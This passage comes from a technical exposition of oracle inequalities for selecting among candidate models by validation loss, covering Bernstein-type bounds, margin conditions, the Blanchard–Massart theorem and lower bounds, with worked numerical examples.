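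For 100 classifiers that all have a risk of 8%, with Bernstein numbers (1, 0.12), the right side at 10,000 examples is 0.13 for p = 2 and 0.059 for p = 1 with δ = 0.1. Both are far above the value of about 0.012 that Bernstein's inequality and the union bound give for the largest deviation in 95% of validation samples. The factor of 8 is larger than necessary, and van der Vaart and colleagues say that the logarithm may not be optimal at p = 2, where its square root should be enough. The right side shrinks faster for p = 1 as the number of examples grows. With a million examples, it is 0.0006 for p = 1 and 0.013 for p = 2.

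### When the tail is too heavy

Without Bernstein numbers, one can use Chebyshev's inequality, but the bound then contains a power of K. For losses that are never negative, one can avoid most of this factor.

The comparison between winner and oracle can fail in two ways. Some candidate's validation loss may be far below its risk, or the oracle's may be far above. The first kind of failure concerns all K candidates, so it needs an exponential bound. But a loss that is never negative cannot pull an average down very far. For x ≥ 0, exp(−x) is at most 1 − x + x²/2, and the usual argument then gives

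P(R(k) − R̂(k) ≥ t) ≤ exp(−n1 t²/(2 E f²)),

which requires only a finite second moment. *Non-asymptotic estimates of the minimal risk in statistical learning* (2026) likewise observes that a one-sided Bernstein inequality does not need exponential moments. The second kind of failure concerns only the oracle, so Chebyshev's inequality is needed just once, and K does not enter.

With 100 candidates, 10,000 examples and η = 0.05, this argument limits the shortfall to 0.13 if the losses have second moments of at most 3 and variances of at most 0.75, the values for U^(−1/3). Chebyshev's inequality applied to all 100 candidates gives 0.77. A bound of order 1/√n1 that depends only logarithmically on K therefore still holds for non-negative losses with finite variance, although it grows faster than before as η shrinks. For squared error, the loss has finite variance only if the noise has a finite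 fourth moment.

Heavy tails do more damage to the faster rates. Mitchell and van de Geer (2009), in *General oracle inequalities for model selection*, measure the tail through the *envelope*, the largest absolute difference on an example between any candidate's loss and the oracle's, after subtracting each loss's mean. They assume that the envelope exceeds x with probability at most (c/x)^s, for some constant c and some s > 1. Under a margin condition that squared error satisfies when predictions and noise variance are bounded, the remainder is of order

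(log K/n1)^(1−1/s).

For s = 4 the exponent is 3/4, and it approaches 1 as the tail gets lighter. The proof truncates the differences at some level, applies Bernstein's inequality to the part below it, and uses the tail assumption to bound the part above. Raising the level increases the scale term in Bernstein's inequality, but lowering it leaves more in the tail, so the proof picks the level that balances the two.

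They also show that this rate is close to the best possible for hold-out selection. In their example, the inputs are fixed, and the true regression function and one of the candidates are zero everywhere. Each of the other candidates is zero except at a single validation input, where it equals n1^(1/(2s)). The noise exceeds u in absolute value with probability (1 + u)^(−s).

A spike has a lower validation loss than the zero function whenever the noise at its input is more than half its height, because the spike is then closer to the outcome than zero is. For each spike, this happens with probability at least 1/(2√n1) when n1 is at least 2^(2s). With √n1 or more spikes, there is a good chance that it happens for at least one of them. The selected candidate then has an excess risk of n1^(1/s)/n1 = n1^(−(1−1/s)), while the oracle's is zero. With s = 4, 10,000 validation examples and 100 spikes,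 the selector chooses a spike at least 39% of the time, and the excess risk is then 0.001, ten times 1/n1. With 1,000 spikes, the probability of choosing a spike is above 99%.

The example depends on having many candidates, each designed to exploit one unlucky outcome. With far fewer than √n1 candidates, Mitchell and van de Geer obtain a smaller remainder for squared error, of order K^(2/s)/n1, if the noise has a finite moment of order s. This remainder shrinks as fast in n1 as it would with light tails, but the heavy tail replaces the logarithm with a power of K.

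### Penalising candidates with a large scale

Another problem arises when every candidate has Bernstein numbers but the numbers vary widely. The maximal inequality uses the largest M_k and v_k over all the candidates, so one regression function with very large Bernstein numbers can make the bound too loose to be useful, even if a hundred others have small ones.

Van der Vaart and colleagues handle this by adding a penalty to the validation loss. Their selector minimises R̂(k) + λ_k/n, where λ_k is larger for candidates with a larger scale and n = n0 + n1 is the size of the whole dataset. If λ_k is at least M_k², and v_k is at most a constant times R(k)√λ_k, then the expected risk of the selected model is at most

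(1 + 2δ) · E[R(k̃) + λ_k̃/n] + a remainder of order [log(1 + K)]²/n1,

where k̃ is the candidate with the lowest sum of true risk and penalty, and the constant in the remainder depends on δ. The scales of the other candidates no longer appear. A wild candidate pays for its own scale through its penalty and adds to the bound only by increasing K.

The analyst needs a penalty that can be computed without knowing the truth. In one of the paper's examples, the analyst estimates the mean of a Gaussian vector with independent coordinates of variance 1. The scale of a candidate vector's excess loss is proportional to its distance from the unknown true mean. The paper uses the squared length of the candidate plus 1 as the penalty, which is enough because the distance is at most the candidate's length plus the length of the true mean. The remainder depends on the length of the true mean but not on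 the number of coordinates.

For regression, where the scale grows with the square of the predictions, the penalty is the larger of 1 and the fourth power of the candidate's largest prediction. The paper applies it to a grid of up to n² estimators, each tuned to a particular smoothness and size of the regression function. The selected estimator attains the best possible rate, up to a constant, for every smoothness and size. One could avoid the penalty by allowing only estimators whose predictions stay below a cap that rises slowly with n, but the paper calls such a result "practically useless", because the cap would rule out accurate estimates of a large regression function until the sample was enormous.

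The drawback of the penalty is that it puts a squared logarithm in the remainder. For 100 candidates, log(1 + K) is 4.6 and its square is 21. For a grid of n² estimators with n = 10,000, the logarithm is 18 and its square is 339. The square matters most when the number of candidates grows exponentially. If the analyst fits one model for each subset of D variables, there are 2^D candidates, and the remainder is of order D²/n1, whereas an unsquared logarithm would give D/n1.

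## When the shortfall shrinks like one over the validation size

If two of the team's classifiers give different labels on only 2% of inputs, about 200 of the 10,000 validation examples decide which has the lower validation loss. Bernstein's inequality turns this into a smaller bound. Take a candidate's loss minus the oracle's loss on the same example. The difference is −1, 0 or 1, and if the two disagree on at most 2% of inputs, its second moment is at most 0.02. (The inequality stays true with the second moment in place of the variance and the largest possible value in place of b.) For the shortfall to exceed t, some candidate whose risk is more than t above R* must do at least as well as the oracle on the validation sample. If every candidate disagrees with the oracle on at most 2% of inputs, the union bound therefore limits the shortfall, with probability at least 1 − η, to

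√(2 · 0.02 · L/n1) + L/(3n1), where L = log(K/η).

For 100 candidates, 10,000 examples and η = 0.05, this is 0.0058. The basic guarantee gave 0.041, which is useless here because classifiers that disagree on 2% of inputs cannot differ in risk by more than 0.02. The team can check the premise by running all the classifiers on fresh unlabeled inputs and counting disagreements between pairs.

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) reports a gain of similar size in another setting. With 5,000 observations and a standard deviation of a tenth of the range, Bernstein's bound is 0.005 and Hoeffding's is 0.027. Estimating the variance can cancel the gain. In one of the paper's configurations, the empirical version of Bernstein's bound is 0.088, compared with 0.057 when the variance is known and 0.059 for Hoeffding's bound.

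### One power of the risk difference cancels

If the disagreement stays at 2%, the new bound still shrinks only like 1/√n1. A faster rate requires the disagreement to shrink along with the difference in risk.

Suppose each input has one correct label out of two, but the annotators flip 4% of labels at random. The Bayes classifier then has a risk of 4%. Wherever another classifier departs from it, that classifier is wrong 96% of the time instead of 4%, so departing on a share d of inputs costs 0.92d in excess risk. If the oracle happens to be the Bayes classifier, a candidate whose risk is μ higher disagrees with it on exactly μ/0.92 of inputs. By Bernstein's inequality, the probability that this candidate matches or beats the oracle on the validation sample is at most

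exp(−n1 μ²/(2(μ/0.92 + μ/3))) ≈ exp(−0.35 n1 μ).

One factor of μ has cancelled, so the exponent is proportional to μ, and the oracle can lose by bad luck only to candidates whose risk is within order 1/n1 of its own. With a fixed variance, the exponent would be proportional to μ² for small μ, and that range would be of order 1/√n1. For 100 candidates and η = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 0.0022 with 10,000 examples and 0.00022 with 100,000.

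This calculation assumed that the oracle is the Bayes classifier, which is rarely true. Two mediocre classifiers can have equal risks and still disagree often. If both err on 8% of inputs, one on night-time photographs and the other on blurred ones, they may disagree on as many as 16%. Their difference in loss then has a mean of zero but a second moment of 0.16, so the second moment does not shrink with the mean. Comparing every candidate with the Bayes classifier instead of the oracle avoids this problem, but it brings the oracle's own excess risk into the calculation, and the resulting inequality has a leading factor above 1.

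### Subtracting a multiple of the risk

Van der Vaart and colleagues introduce the leading factor in a short lemma. In it, R can stand for either the risk or the excess risk, provided that it is never negative. Start from the fact that the selected candidate has the lowest validation loss, and multiply by 1 + δ for some δ > 0:

0 ≤ (1 + δ)(R̂(k*) − R̂(k̂)).

Add R(k̂) to both sides, then write each validation loss as a risk plus a deviation. Collecting terms gives

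R(k̂) ≤ (1 + 2δ)R* + [(1 + δ)(R̂(k*) − R*) − δR*] + [(1 + δ)(R(k̂) − R̂(k̂)) − δR(k̂)].

With δ = 0, this is the comparison behind the basic guarantee. With δ > 0, each bracket contains a deviation minus a multiple of the risk of the candidate concerned, and the extra 2δR* on the right pays for the subtraction. Since k̂ depends on the validation sample, the lemma replaces each bracket with its maximum over all K candidates:

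R(k̂) ≤ (1 + 2δ)R* + max over k of [(1 + δ)(R̂(k) − R(k)) − δR(k)] + max over k of [(1 + δ)(R(k) − R̂(k)) − δR(k)].

A classifier with risk R has a validation loss with a standard deviation of at most √(R/n1). With 10,000 examples, three standard deviations are at most 0.03√R. Subtracting an allowance of 0.1R reduces this deviation from 0.85 points to about 0.05 points when R = 8%. When R is very small, the deviation is very small even before the subtraction. The remainder is largest at R = 2.25%, where a deviation of 0.45 points minus an allowance of 0.225 leaves 0.225. In general, √(aR) − δR is at most a/(4δ) for every R. Here a = 9/n1 and δ = 0.1, so the largest remainder is proportional to 1/n1, while the deviation alone is proportional to 1/√n1.

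### The oracle inequality of 2006

Both maxima have the form that the maximal inequality for K candidates covers, once 1 + δ is taken outside and δ/(1 + δ) replaces δ. Taking expectations gives the main theorem of van der Vaart and colleagues. For every δ > 0 and every p from 1 to 2,

E R(k̂) ≤ (1 + 2δ) E R(k*) + (1 + δ) · (16 log(1 + K)/n1^(1/p)) · S,

where S is the supremum over θ of

n1^(1/p−1) · M(θ) + [v(θ) · ((1 + δ)/(δR(θ)))^(2−p)]^(1/p).

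The expectations average over both parts of the data, so the R(k*) term is the risk of each dataset's best candidate, averaged over datasets. Here θ is a model that training might produce, R(θ) is its risk, and (M(θ), v(θ)) is a pair of Bernstein numbers for its loss. The supremum is over all such models, not just the K candidates at hand, because different training data would have produced different candidates. The constant 16 is the sum of two factors of 8 from the maximal inequality, one for each bracket.

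The exponent p describes how the spread of the loss changes with the risk. For the supremum to be finite, there must be a constant D with

v(θ) ≤ D · R(θ)^(2−p)

for every θ. At p = 2 this only requires the spread to stay below a constant. The remainder is then of order log(1 + K)/√n1, the factor containing 1/δ disappears, and δ can be zero. At p = 1 the spread has to shrink in proportion to the risk. The remainder is then of order log(1 + K)/n1, but it grows like 1/δ as the leading factor approaches 1.

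Values of p between 1 and 2 give intermediate rates, for the same reason as in the example with the allowance. A typical deviation is √(D · R^(2−p)/n1), which exceeds the allowance δR only when the candidate's risk R is below (D/(δ²n1))^(1/p). This threshold is of order n1^(−1/p), and so is the remainder.

Van der Vaart and colleagues also describe when to expect p = 1. Suppose that, for some distance between models, the excess risk is at least the squared distance to the best possible model, and the second moment of the excess loss is at most D times that squared distance. Then the second moment is at most D times the excess risk, which is the condition for p = 1. The first property is typical near a minimum, where the risk curves upwards like a parabola. The second holds if moving a model by a small distance changes its loss by a comparable amount.

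### Squared error and absolute error

Squared error fits this description. Let h again be the difference between a candidate's prediction and the true regression function, with |h| ≤ A. The excess risk is E h², and the Bernstein numbers found earlier have v = (16ρ/τ² + 3A²) E h². So p = 1, and for A ≥ 1 the remainder is of order A² log(1 + K)/(δn1).

The constants, however, are large. In the earlier example with Gaussian noise, where A = 1 and v was about 47 times the excess risk, the remainder for 100 candidates, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.1 is about 4.3, although no candidate can have an excess risk above 1. The bound is therefore uninformative until n1 reaches about 43,000.

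For absolute error, the target is the conditional median of the outcome, so h now measures the distance from that median. The excess loss has the pair (A, 1.5 E h²) found earlier, so we only need to compare E h² with the excess risk. Van der Vaart and colleagues assume that shifting a prediction away from the median by u raises the expected absolute error by an amount between two constant multiples of min(u², |u|). The excess risk is then comparable to E min(h², |h|). Because h² = min(h², |h|) · max(|h|, 1), E h² is at most a constant times max(A, 1) times the excess risk. Again p = 1, and for A ≥ 1 the remainder grows with A instead of A².

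The assumption about shifts requires enough noise near the median. If the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability, every prediction within 1 of the truth has the same expected absolute error. A candidate can then have zero excess risk even though its excess loss varies, so no constant D works.

### Classification near the decision boundary

In classification, the excess loss is nonzero only where the candidate and the Bayes classifier disagree. If d is the probability that they disagree, van der Vaart and colleagues get the Bernstein numbers (1, 1.5d). The question is how large d can be when the excess risk is small.

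The answer depends on how many inputs have nearly balanced labels. Let q be the probability of label 1 given the input. Disagreeing with the Bayes classifier at an input costs |2q − 1| in risk, which is close to zero when q is close to one half. A classifier can therefore disagree on many such inputs at little cost. The *margin condition* of Mammen and Tsybakov limits this. It requires constants c > 0 and γ ≥ 1 such that every classifier satisfies

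R ≥ c · d^γ,

where R is its excess risk.

The condition follows from a limit on the share of nearly balanced inputs. Suppose that |q − 1/2| ≤ t has probability at most C·t^α for every t > 0. A disagreement occurs either at such an input or at one where it costs more than 2t. The second kind has a total probability of at most R/(2t), so

d ≤ C·t^α + R/(2t).

Choosing t = R^(1/(1+α)) makes both terms proportional to R^(α/(1+α)). This is the margin condition with γ = 1 + 1/α.

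Suppose the input is uniform on (0, 1) and q equals the input. The Bayes classifier switches labels at 0.5. A classifier that switches at 0.6 disagrees with it on 10% of inputs, but its excess risk is only 1 percentage point, because q is between 0.5 and 0.6 on those inputs. In general, an error of s in the threshold adds s² to the risk, so γ = 2. With randomly flipped labels, every disagreement adds 0.92 to the expected loss, so γ = 1.

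Under the margin condition, v = 1.5d is at most a constant times R^(1/γ). So 2 − p = 1/γ, and the remainder is of order log(1 + K)/n1^(γ/(2γ−1)).

| γ | α | Label probabilities | p | Order in n1 | Value at n1 = 10,000 | Increase in n1 that halves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | q stays away from 1/2 | 1 | 1/n1 | 0.0001 | 2 times |
| 2 | 1 | q crosses 1/2 at a steady slope | 3/2 | 1/n1^(2/3) | 0.0022 | 2.8 times |
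| infinite | 0 | no restriction | 2 | 1/√n1 | 0.01 | 4 times |

The values omit the constants and the logarithm. The last row always applies, because a distribution that satisfies the condition for one γ also satisfies it for any larger one.

The margin condition concerns only the distribution of the data. *Aggregated Hold-Out* (2019) assumes the same kind of condition in its classification theorem, which therefore holds for any family of classification rules. The paper's results for other losses cover only a specific type of learning rule.

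In *Optimal oracle inequality for aggregation of classifiers under low noise condition*, Lecué improves the remainder to (log K/n)^(γ/(2γ−1)), with the logarithm inside the power, and shows that this is the best possible order. For a million classifiers and no restriction on q, this reduces the logarithmic factor from 13.8 to 3.7. Lecué's procedure combines the classifiers using exponential weights instead of selecting one.

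### Whole risk or excess risk

We can get p = 1 without any margin condition if the loss lies between 0 and B. Its square is then at most B times the loss, so its second moment is at most B times the risk. Such a loss has the Bernstein numbers (B, 1.5B·R), and the remainder is of order log(1 + K)/n1 for every distribution.

However, R is now the whole risk, including the part that no predictor can avoid. With R* = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the leading factor allows a shortfall of 2δR*, or 1 percentage point, however many validation examples there are. Reducing δ lowers this allowance but raises the remainder, which is of order log(1 + K)/(δn1). The best choice of δ leaves a shortfall of order √(R* log(1 + K)/n1), which is the slow rate again, but with the oracle's risk under the square root. The unconditional version is therefore fast only when the oracle hardly ever errs, as it might when the labels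 are clean and one candidate is very accurate.

When we measure excess risk, the leading factor no longer multiplies the unavoidable part of the risk, but we also lose the automatic bound on the variance. Excess losses can be negative, so their mean can be small even when their variance is large. *General nonexact oracle inequalities for classes with a subexponential envelope* (2012) describes this as one of the major differences between "exact" inequalities, whose leading factor is 1, and "nonexact" ones. Fast exact inequalities typically rest on a *Bernstein condition*, which requires the second moment of the difference between a function's loss and the loss of the best function in the class to be at most a constant times the difference in their risks. The paper notes that this condition depends on the geometry of the problem and can fail. It also distinguishes the Bernstein condition from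 the margin condition, which compares each function with the best of all possible functions. The night-time and blurred photographs violate the Bernstein condition, even if label noise is uniform and the margin condition holds with γ = 1.

### The Blanchard–Massart theorem

Blanchard and Massart (2006), commenting on the same Koltchinskii lecture as van de Geer, gave a single proof that covers all of these rates and has much smaller constants. They adapted it from Massart's lecture notes on concentration inequalities.

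Let the loss lie between 0 and 1. Write f_k for candidate k's excess loss on a fresh example, r(k) for its mean, which is the excess risk, and s_k for the square root of its second moment. Let k* be the oracle as before. Instead of an exponent p, the theorem uses a function φ that links the two quantities:

r(k) ≥ φ(s_k) for every candidate k.

φ must be convex with φ(0) = 0, and φ(s)/s² must never decrease as s grows. For example, φ(s) = 0.92s² describes the labels with 4% random flips. Under the margin condition, φ(s) = c·s^(2γ). The theorem also needs the *convex conjugate* of φ, which is defined as φ*(u) = the largest value of su − φ(s) over all s ≥ 0.

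For at least two candidates and any ε between 0 and 1, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − η,

r(k̂) ≤ ((1 + ε)/(1 − ε)) · r(k*) + (L/(1 − ε)) · ((4/ε) · φ*(1/√n1) + 1/(3n1)),

where L = log(K/η) as before. The same bound holds for the expected excess risk given the training data if 1 + log K replaces L.

The proof begins, as usual, by noting that because k̂ has the lowest validation loss, r(k̂) − r(k*) is at most the amount by which the validation average of f_k̂ − f_k* falls below its mean.

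Bernstein's inequality and the union bound control this amount for all candidates at once. The root mean square of f_k − f_k* is at most s_k + s_k*, by the triangle inequality. With probability at least 1 − η, therefore,

r(k̂) − r(k*) ≤ √(2L/n1) · (s_k̂ + s_k*) + L/(3n1).

Next, the proof trades each s for a small multiple of the excess risk. By the definition of the conjugate, su ≤ φ(s) + φ*(u) for any s and u. Applying this to √ε·s and √(2L/(εn1)), whose product is √(2L/n1)·s, gives

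√(2L/n1) · s ≤ φ(√ε·s) + φ*(√(2L/(εn1))).

Since φ(s)/s² never decreases, φ(√ε·s) is at most ε·φ(s), which is at most ε times the excess risk. The same property implies that φ*(u)/u² never increases, so the last term is at most (2L/ε) · φ*(1/√n1), because 2L/ε is at least 1.

Using this for both k̂ and k* gives

r(k̂) − r(k*) ≤ ε·r(k̂) + ε·r(k*) + (4L/ε) · φ*(1/√n1) + L/(3n1).

Moving ε·r(k̂) to the left and dividing by 1 − ε completes the proof.

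If φ(s) = a·s² for some constant a, then φ*(u) = u²/(4a), so φ*(1/√n1) = 1/(4a·n1), which is the fast rate. This case covers the flipped labels, and squared error when outcomes and predictions lie between 0 and 1, where a = 1/4 is enough. For φ(s) = c·s^(2γ), the conjugate at 1/√n1 is of order 1/n1^(γ/(2γ−1)), as in the table. Without the step that takes 2L/ε out of φ*, the logarithm would stay inside the power, as in Lecué's bound.

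### Why validation adapts to the noise

The selection procedure does not depend on φ, which appears only in the analysis. The team counts validation errors the same way whether the annotators flip 4% of labels or the labels of most inputs are close to coin tosses. The bound holds for every φ that satisfies the conditions, including the most favourable one, so the selector gets the fast rate when the distribution allows it, and the team does not need to know or estimate γ.

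Adapting to the noise condition is harder with penalised selection, because the right penalty depends on how much a model overfits, which depends on the noise. Blanchard and Massart called it painstakingly difficult to design such adaptive penalties for classification. The available solutions involved constants that were either far too pessimistic or dependent on unknown features of the distribution. Blanchard and Massart found it "somewhat disappointing" that a method as crude as hold-out works so well. But they saw reason to keep working on penalties, because hold-out may fail when the observations are independent but not identically distributed, as in regression with fixed inputs.

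A fast remainder is useful only if it is small compared with the oracle's excess risk. Blanchard and Massart argue that it usually is. Suppose each candidate minimises the average loss over some model, and the training part is as large as the validation part. The standard upper bound on a candidate's excess risk then includes one term for the random fluctuations that also affect validation and another for the model's complexity. The bound is therefore at least of the order of φ*(1/√n1), and typically much larger. If the number of candidates grows no faster than a power of n1, the factor log K has little effect.

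This argument compares the remainder with an upper bound on the candidates' excess risks, but some candidates do better than their bounds. Van der Vaart and colleagues compare the rates directly for classification. In a standard setting, the best achievable excess risk is of order n^(−γ/(2γ−1+ρ)), where ρ between 0 and 1 measures the complexity of the possible decision regions. For γ = 1 and ρ = 1/2, this is n^(−2/3), while the remainder shrinks like 1/n1. In regression, a model with a fixed number of parameters that contains the true function has an excess risk of order 1/n, so the remainder is of the same order as the excess risk and is not negligible.

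### What the constants do to the bounds

For a sample of a given size, constants can matter more than rates. The table uses 100 classifiers, 10,000 validation examples and an oracle with a risk of 5%. Both theorems apply to the whole risk without further assumptions. In the Blanchard–Massart theorem, f_k is then the loss itself, and φ(s) = s² because a loss of 0 or 1 equals its own square. The last row instead measures excess risk. It assumes that 4% of labels are flipped, so the oracle's excess risk is 1 percentage point.

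| Bound | Type | Leading factor | Shortfall allowed by the factor | Remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Vaart and colleagues, δ = 0.1 | expected | 1.20 | 0.010 | 0.142 | 0.152 |
| Blanchard and Massart, ε = 0.1 | expected | 1.22 | 0.011 | 0.006 | 0.018 |
| Blanchard and Massart, ε = 0.1 | 95% | 1.22 | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.020 |
| Basic guarantee | expected | 1 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
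| Basic guarantee | 95% | 1 | 0 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| Blanchard and Massart on excess risk, ε = 0.1 | expected | 1.22 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.009 |

The first two rows have the same rate and nearly the same leading factor, but their remainders differ by a factor of 22. The logarithm over n1 is multiplied by 308 in the first row and by 11.5 in the second. The 2006 theorem bounds two maxima, each with the maximal inequality's factor of 8, and multiplies the variance by 1.5 when it forms Bernstein numbers. Blanchard and Massart apply Bernstein's inequality once, to the difference from the oracle. Even at the best value of δ, about 0.3, the first bound still totals 0.10.

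The basic guarantee, despite its slow rate, gives a smaller bound on expected shortfall than either theorem applied to the whole risk. Optimising ε lowers 0.018 only to about 0.016. At an oracle risk of 5%, the variance of the loss is not small enough for the more refined argument to improve the bound on expected shortfall, although it halves the bound that holds with 95% probability. The clear improvement is in the last row, which depends on an assumption about label noise that the team would have to justify. The assumption affects only what the team can promise, since the team selects the same classifier in every row.

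### Two uses from 2026

Recent papers mostly use these results to show that tuning does not worsen the convergence rate. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* studies classifiers when an attacker may move each input by a small distance. The best amount of smoothing depends on how smooth q is in each direction, which is unknown, so the method fits one classifier for each combination of bandwidths on a grid and selects one by validation. With two input variables, 10,000 examples and no attack, the paper's rules give 120 combinations and a validation set of 1,086 examples.

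The paper must first bound the variance of the excess loss under attack. This loss is nonzero only if the classifier disagrees with the Bayes classifier or if the attacker can change its prediction. The margin condition limits the probability of disagreement. If the attacker can change the prediction, it can always cause an error, while the Bayes classifier without an attack errs at most half the time. The excess risk at each such input is therefore at least one half, so such inputs must be rare if the classifier's overall excess risk is small. The variance is again at most a constant times the excess risk raised to the power α/(1 + α).

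The oracle inequality bounds the selected classifier's expected excess risk by twice that of the best candidate plus a remainder of order (log(2K)/n1)^((1+α)/(2+α)). The exponent equals γ/(2γ−1). If the average smoothness times α is less than the number of input variables, the remainder shrinks faster than the best possible learning rate, so the selected classifier learns as fast as if the smoothness had been known. The paper contrasts this with another tuning method for regression under attack, which loses a logarithmic factor.

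*Resolvable Fourier Degree and Minimax Estimation on the Boolean Hypercube* applies the same idea to squared error with a far larger set of candidates. The regression function depends on at most s of d yes-or-no variables, but we don't know which. The method uses half of the data to fit one candidate for every set of s variables and the other half to select among them. With d = 1,000 and s = 20, there are about 3 × 10^41 candidates, but the logarithm of that number is only 96. With 100,000 examples, the logarithm divided by the sample size is about 0.001, so judging by the rate, choosing the variables adds almost no error.

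The proof supports a much weaker statement at this sample size. The paper leaves the constant in the remainder unspecified, but tracing it through the proof gives 6,144 times the sum of one and the noise variance. With a noise variance of 1, the remainder is about 24, while the error of any candidate is at most 1. The paper needs only the rate, to show how the error added by selection grows with the number of variables. The procedure is also computationally impractical, since its running time grows exponentially with s.

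## The leading factor and the limits of selecting a single model

With δ fixed, the leading factor in the fast inequality allows the selected model's excess risk to exceed the oracle's by a fixed proportion, however many validation examples there are. Juditsky, Rigollet and Tsybakov (2008), in *Learning by Mirror Averaging*, point out that such an inequality does not show that the selected model gets close to the oracle. A sharp inequality, with leading factor 1, does show this if its remainder shrinks to zero.

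### The best choice of δ

Write r* for the oracle's excess risk. In the fast case, p = 1, the theorem of van der Vaart and colleagues bounds the selected candidate's expected excess risk, for any δ between 0 and 1, by

(1 + 2δ)r* + A/δ,

where A is of order log K/n1. The expected shortfall is therefore at most 2δr* + A/δ. A large δ inflates the first term and a small δ the second. The sum is smallest where the two are equal, at δ = √(A/(2r*)), and its value there is 2√(2Ar*). If r* is below A/2, this formula gives a δ above 1, but δ = 1 already limits the shortfall to 2r* + A, which is less than 2A. Up to constants, the expected shortfall is at most the larger of

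√(r* log K/n1) and log K/n1.

Like φ in Blanchard and Massart's theorem, δ appears only in the analysis, so benefiting from this doesn't require knowing r*. Van der Vaart and colleagues note that δ can tend to zero as the sample grows, which makes their inequality sharp but the remainder larger.

The table shows the same optimisation applied to Blanchard and Massart's bound, with ε in place of δ. It assumes 100 classifiers and labels with 4% random flips.

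| Oracle's excess risk | Best ε at n1 = 10,000 | Limit on expected shortfall, n1 = 10,000 | Same, n1 = 1,000,000 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.0028 | 0.000028 | 100 times |
| 0.0001 | 0.44 | 0.0030 | 0.000085 | 35 times |
| 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.0085 | 0.00071 | 12 times |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.024 | 0.0022 | 11 times |

A hundred times more data cuts the limit by a factor of 100 when the oracle is perfect, but only by a factor of about 11 when the oracle is 10 points above the Bayes classifier, which is close to the slow rate's factor of 10. The basic guarantee, which does not take the label noise into account, gives 0.015 and 0.0015 for the two sample sizes, so it is better than the refined bound in the last row.

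Mitchell and van de Geer reach the same two regimes without a δ. Suppose that the second moment of a candidate's excess loss is at most C² times its excess risk, and let b measure the scale of the losses. With Δ = 2 log(2K)/n1 and at least three candidates, they show that the selected candidate's expected excess risk is at most

(√r* + C√Δ + bΔ/√r*)².

Expanding the square gives r*, a cross term 2C√(r*Δ), and smaller terms. The cross term is again of order √(r* log K/n1). In the third row of the table, it accounts for 0.0068 of the 0.0089 total. When r* is at most bΔ, the whole expression can be replaced with (C + 2√b)²Δ, which is of order log K/n1.

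A weaker margin condition changes both regimes. Lecué's habilitation thesis, *Interplay between concentration, complexity and geometry in learning theory* (2011), bounds the expected shortfall by a constant times the larger of √(r*^(1/γ) log K/n1) and (log K/n1)^(γ/(2γ−1)). As γ grows, r* matters less and both terms approach √(log K/n1).

### Two constant predictions and a coin

A small example shows that the square-root shortfall does occur. Each outcome is 1 with probability 0.505 and 0 otherwise, there are no inputs, and the loss is squared error. One candidate always predicts 1 and has risk 0.495, and the other always predicts 0 and has risk 0.505.

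Validation picks the candidate that predicts the more common outcome. Among 10,000 outcomes, the number of ones has a mean of 5,050 and a standard deviation of 50, so validation picks the worse candidate about 16% of the time. That mistake raises the expected loss by 0.01, so the expected shortfall is about 0.0016. A constant prediction of 1/2 would have a loss of 1/4 on every outcome, much less than either candidate's expected loss, but a selector cannot return it.

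A more sophisticated selector would not help. Suppose the coin's probability of giving a 1 might instead be 0.495. A selector biased towards predicting 1 does better on the first coin but worse on the second. Following the majority gives the lowest possible average error probability over the two coins, so every selector picks the worse candidate at least 16% of the time on at least one of them.

The error probability stays at about 16% for other sample sizes if the coin changes with the sample size, so that the probability of a 1 differs from one half by 1/(2√n1). The candidates' risks then differ by 1/√n1, and the expected shortfall is 0.16/√n1. With the original coin and 100,000 outcomes, the error probability is below 0.1% and the expected shortfall is below 0.00001.

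Validation can select the worse candidate even when the outcomes have no noise. In an example of Lecué's, the outcome is always 0, and the input is 1 or −1 with nearly equal probability. One candidate wrongly predicts 1 when the input is 1, and the other does so when it is −1. Because the inputs are random, validation selects the worse candidate with a probability that does not vanish as the sample grows, which increases the expected loss by order 1/√n1.

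### A lower bound that grows with the number of candidates

Juditsky and colleagues extend this to K candidates. They prove that, for squared error, every selector has a worst-case expected shortfall of at least a constant times

σ√(log K/n1),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. This covers validation loss with or without a penalty, and any other rule that returns one of the candidates.

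In their construction, each observation is a vector with K coordinates. Every coordinate contains independent Gaussian noise, and one also has a small positive mean, (σ/2)√(log K/n1). Candidate k predicts 1 in coordinate k and 0 in the others. The loss is half the squared distance between prediction and observation, minus a term that is the same for every candidate. The oracle is the candidate for the coordinate with the positive mean, and every other candidate has a risk higher by exactly that mean.

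A selector therefore has to find the right coordinate. Averaging over the sample reduces the noise in each coordinate to a standard deviation of σ/√n1, but the largest of K such averages is around σ√(2 log K/n1), nearly three times the positive mean. With 100 candidates, 10,000 observations and σ = 1, the oracle has the lowest validation loss only about 9% of the time, and the expected shortfall is 0.0097. Since the coordinates are interchangeable, no other selector has a better worst case.

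The formal proof measures how much information the sample contains about which coordinate has the positive mean. For any two choices of that coordinate, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of the whole sample is only (log K)/4. A standard result on testing many hypotheses then implies that, for at least one choice, the selector is wrong with probability above a fixed constant.

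Rigollet and Tsybakov (2012) show in *Sparse Estimation by Exponential Weighting* that, for regression with fixed inputs and Gaussian noise, the candidate with the lowest validation loss has an expected shortfall of at most 4σ√(2 log K/n1). For some lists of candidates, no selector improves on this bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case. They conclude that a selector cannot combine a leading factor of 1 with a remainder of order log K/n1. Mitchell and van de Geer had conjectured that selection by validation loss could not achieve this combination in general.

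*Hyper-sparse optimal aggregation* (Gaïffas and Lecué, 2018) gives a more explicit bad case. The input is a random number between 0 and 1, and candidate j predicts 1 or −1 according to the input's j-th binary digit. The true regression function is close to zero and depends slightly on one digit. If the penalties are below a small multiple of √(log K/n1), selection by penalised loss has a shortfall of order √(log K/n1) with a probability that does not shrink. Standard penalties for a finite list are of order log K/n1, so the result covers them. In simulations with 5,000 repetitions and no penalty, the average shortfall closely followed √(log K/n1).

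### Why the fast bounds still hold

In all of these examples the oracle is poor. The best possible prediction for the coin is 0.505, and the oracle's excess risk is 0.245. The leading factor multiplies this excess risk, so the fast inequality easily allows a shortfall of 0.0016. With K coordinates, the oracle predicts 1 where the true mean is about 0.01, and its excess risk is 0.49.

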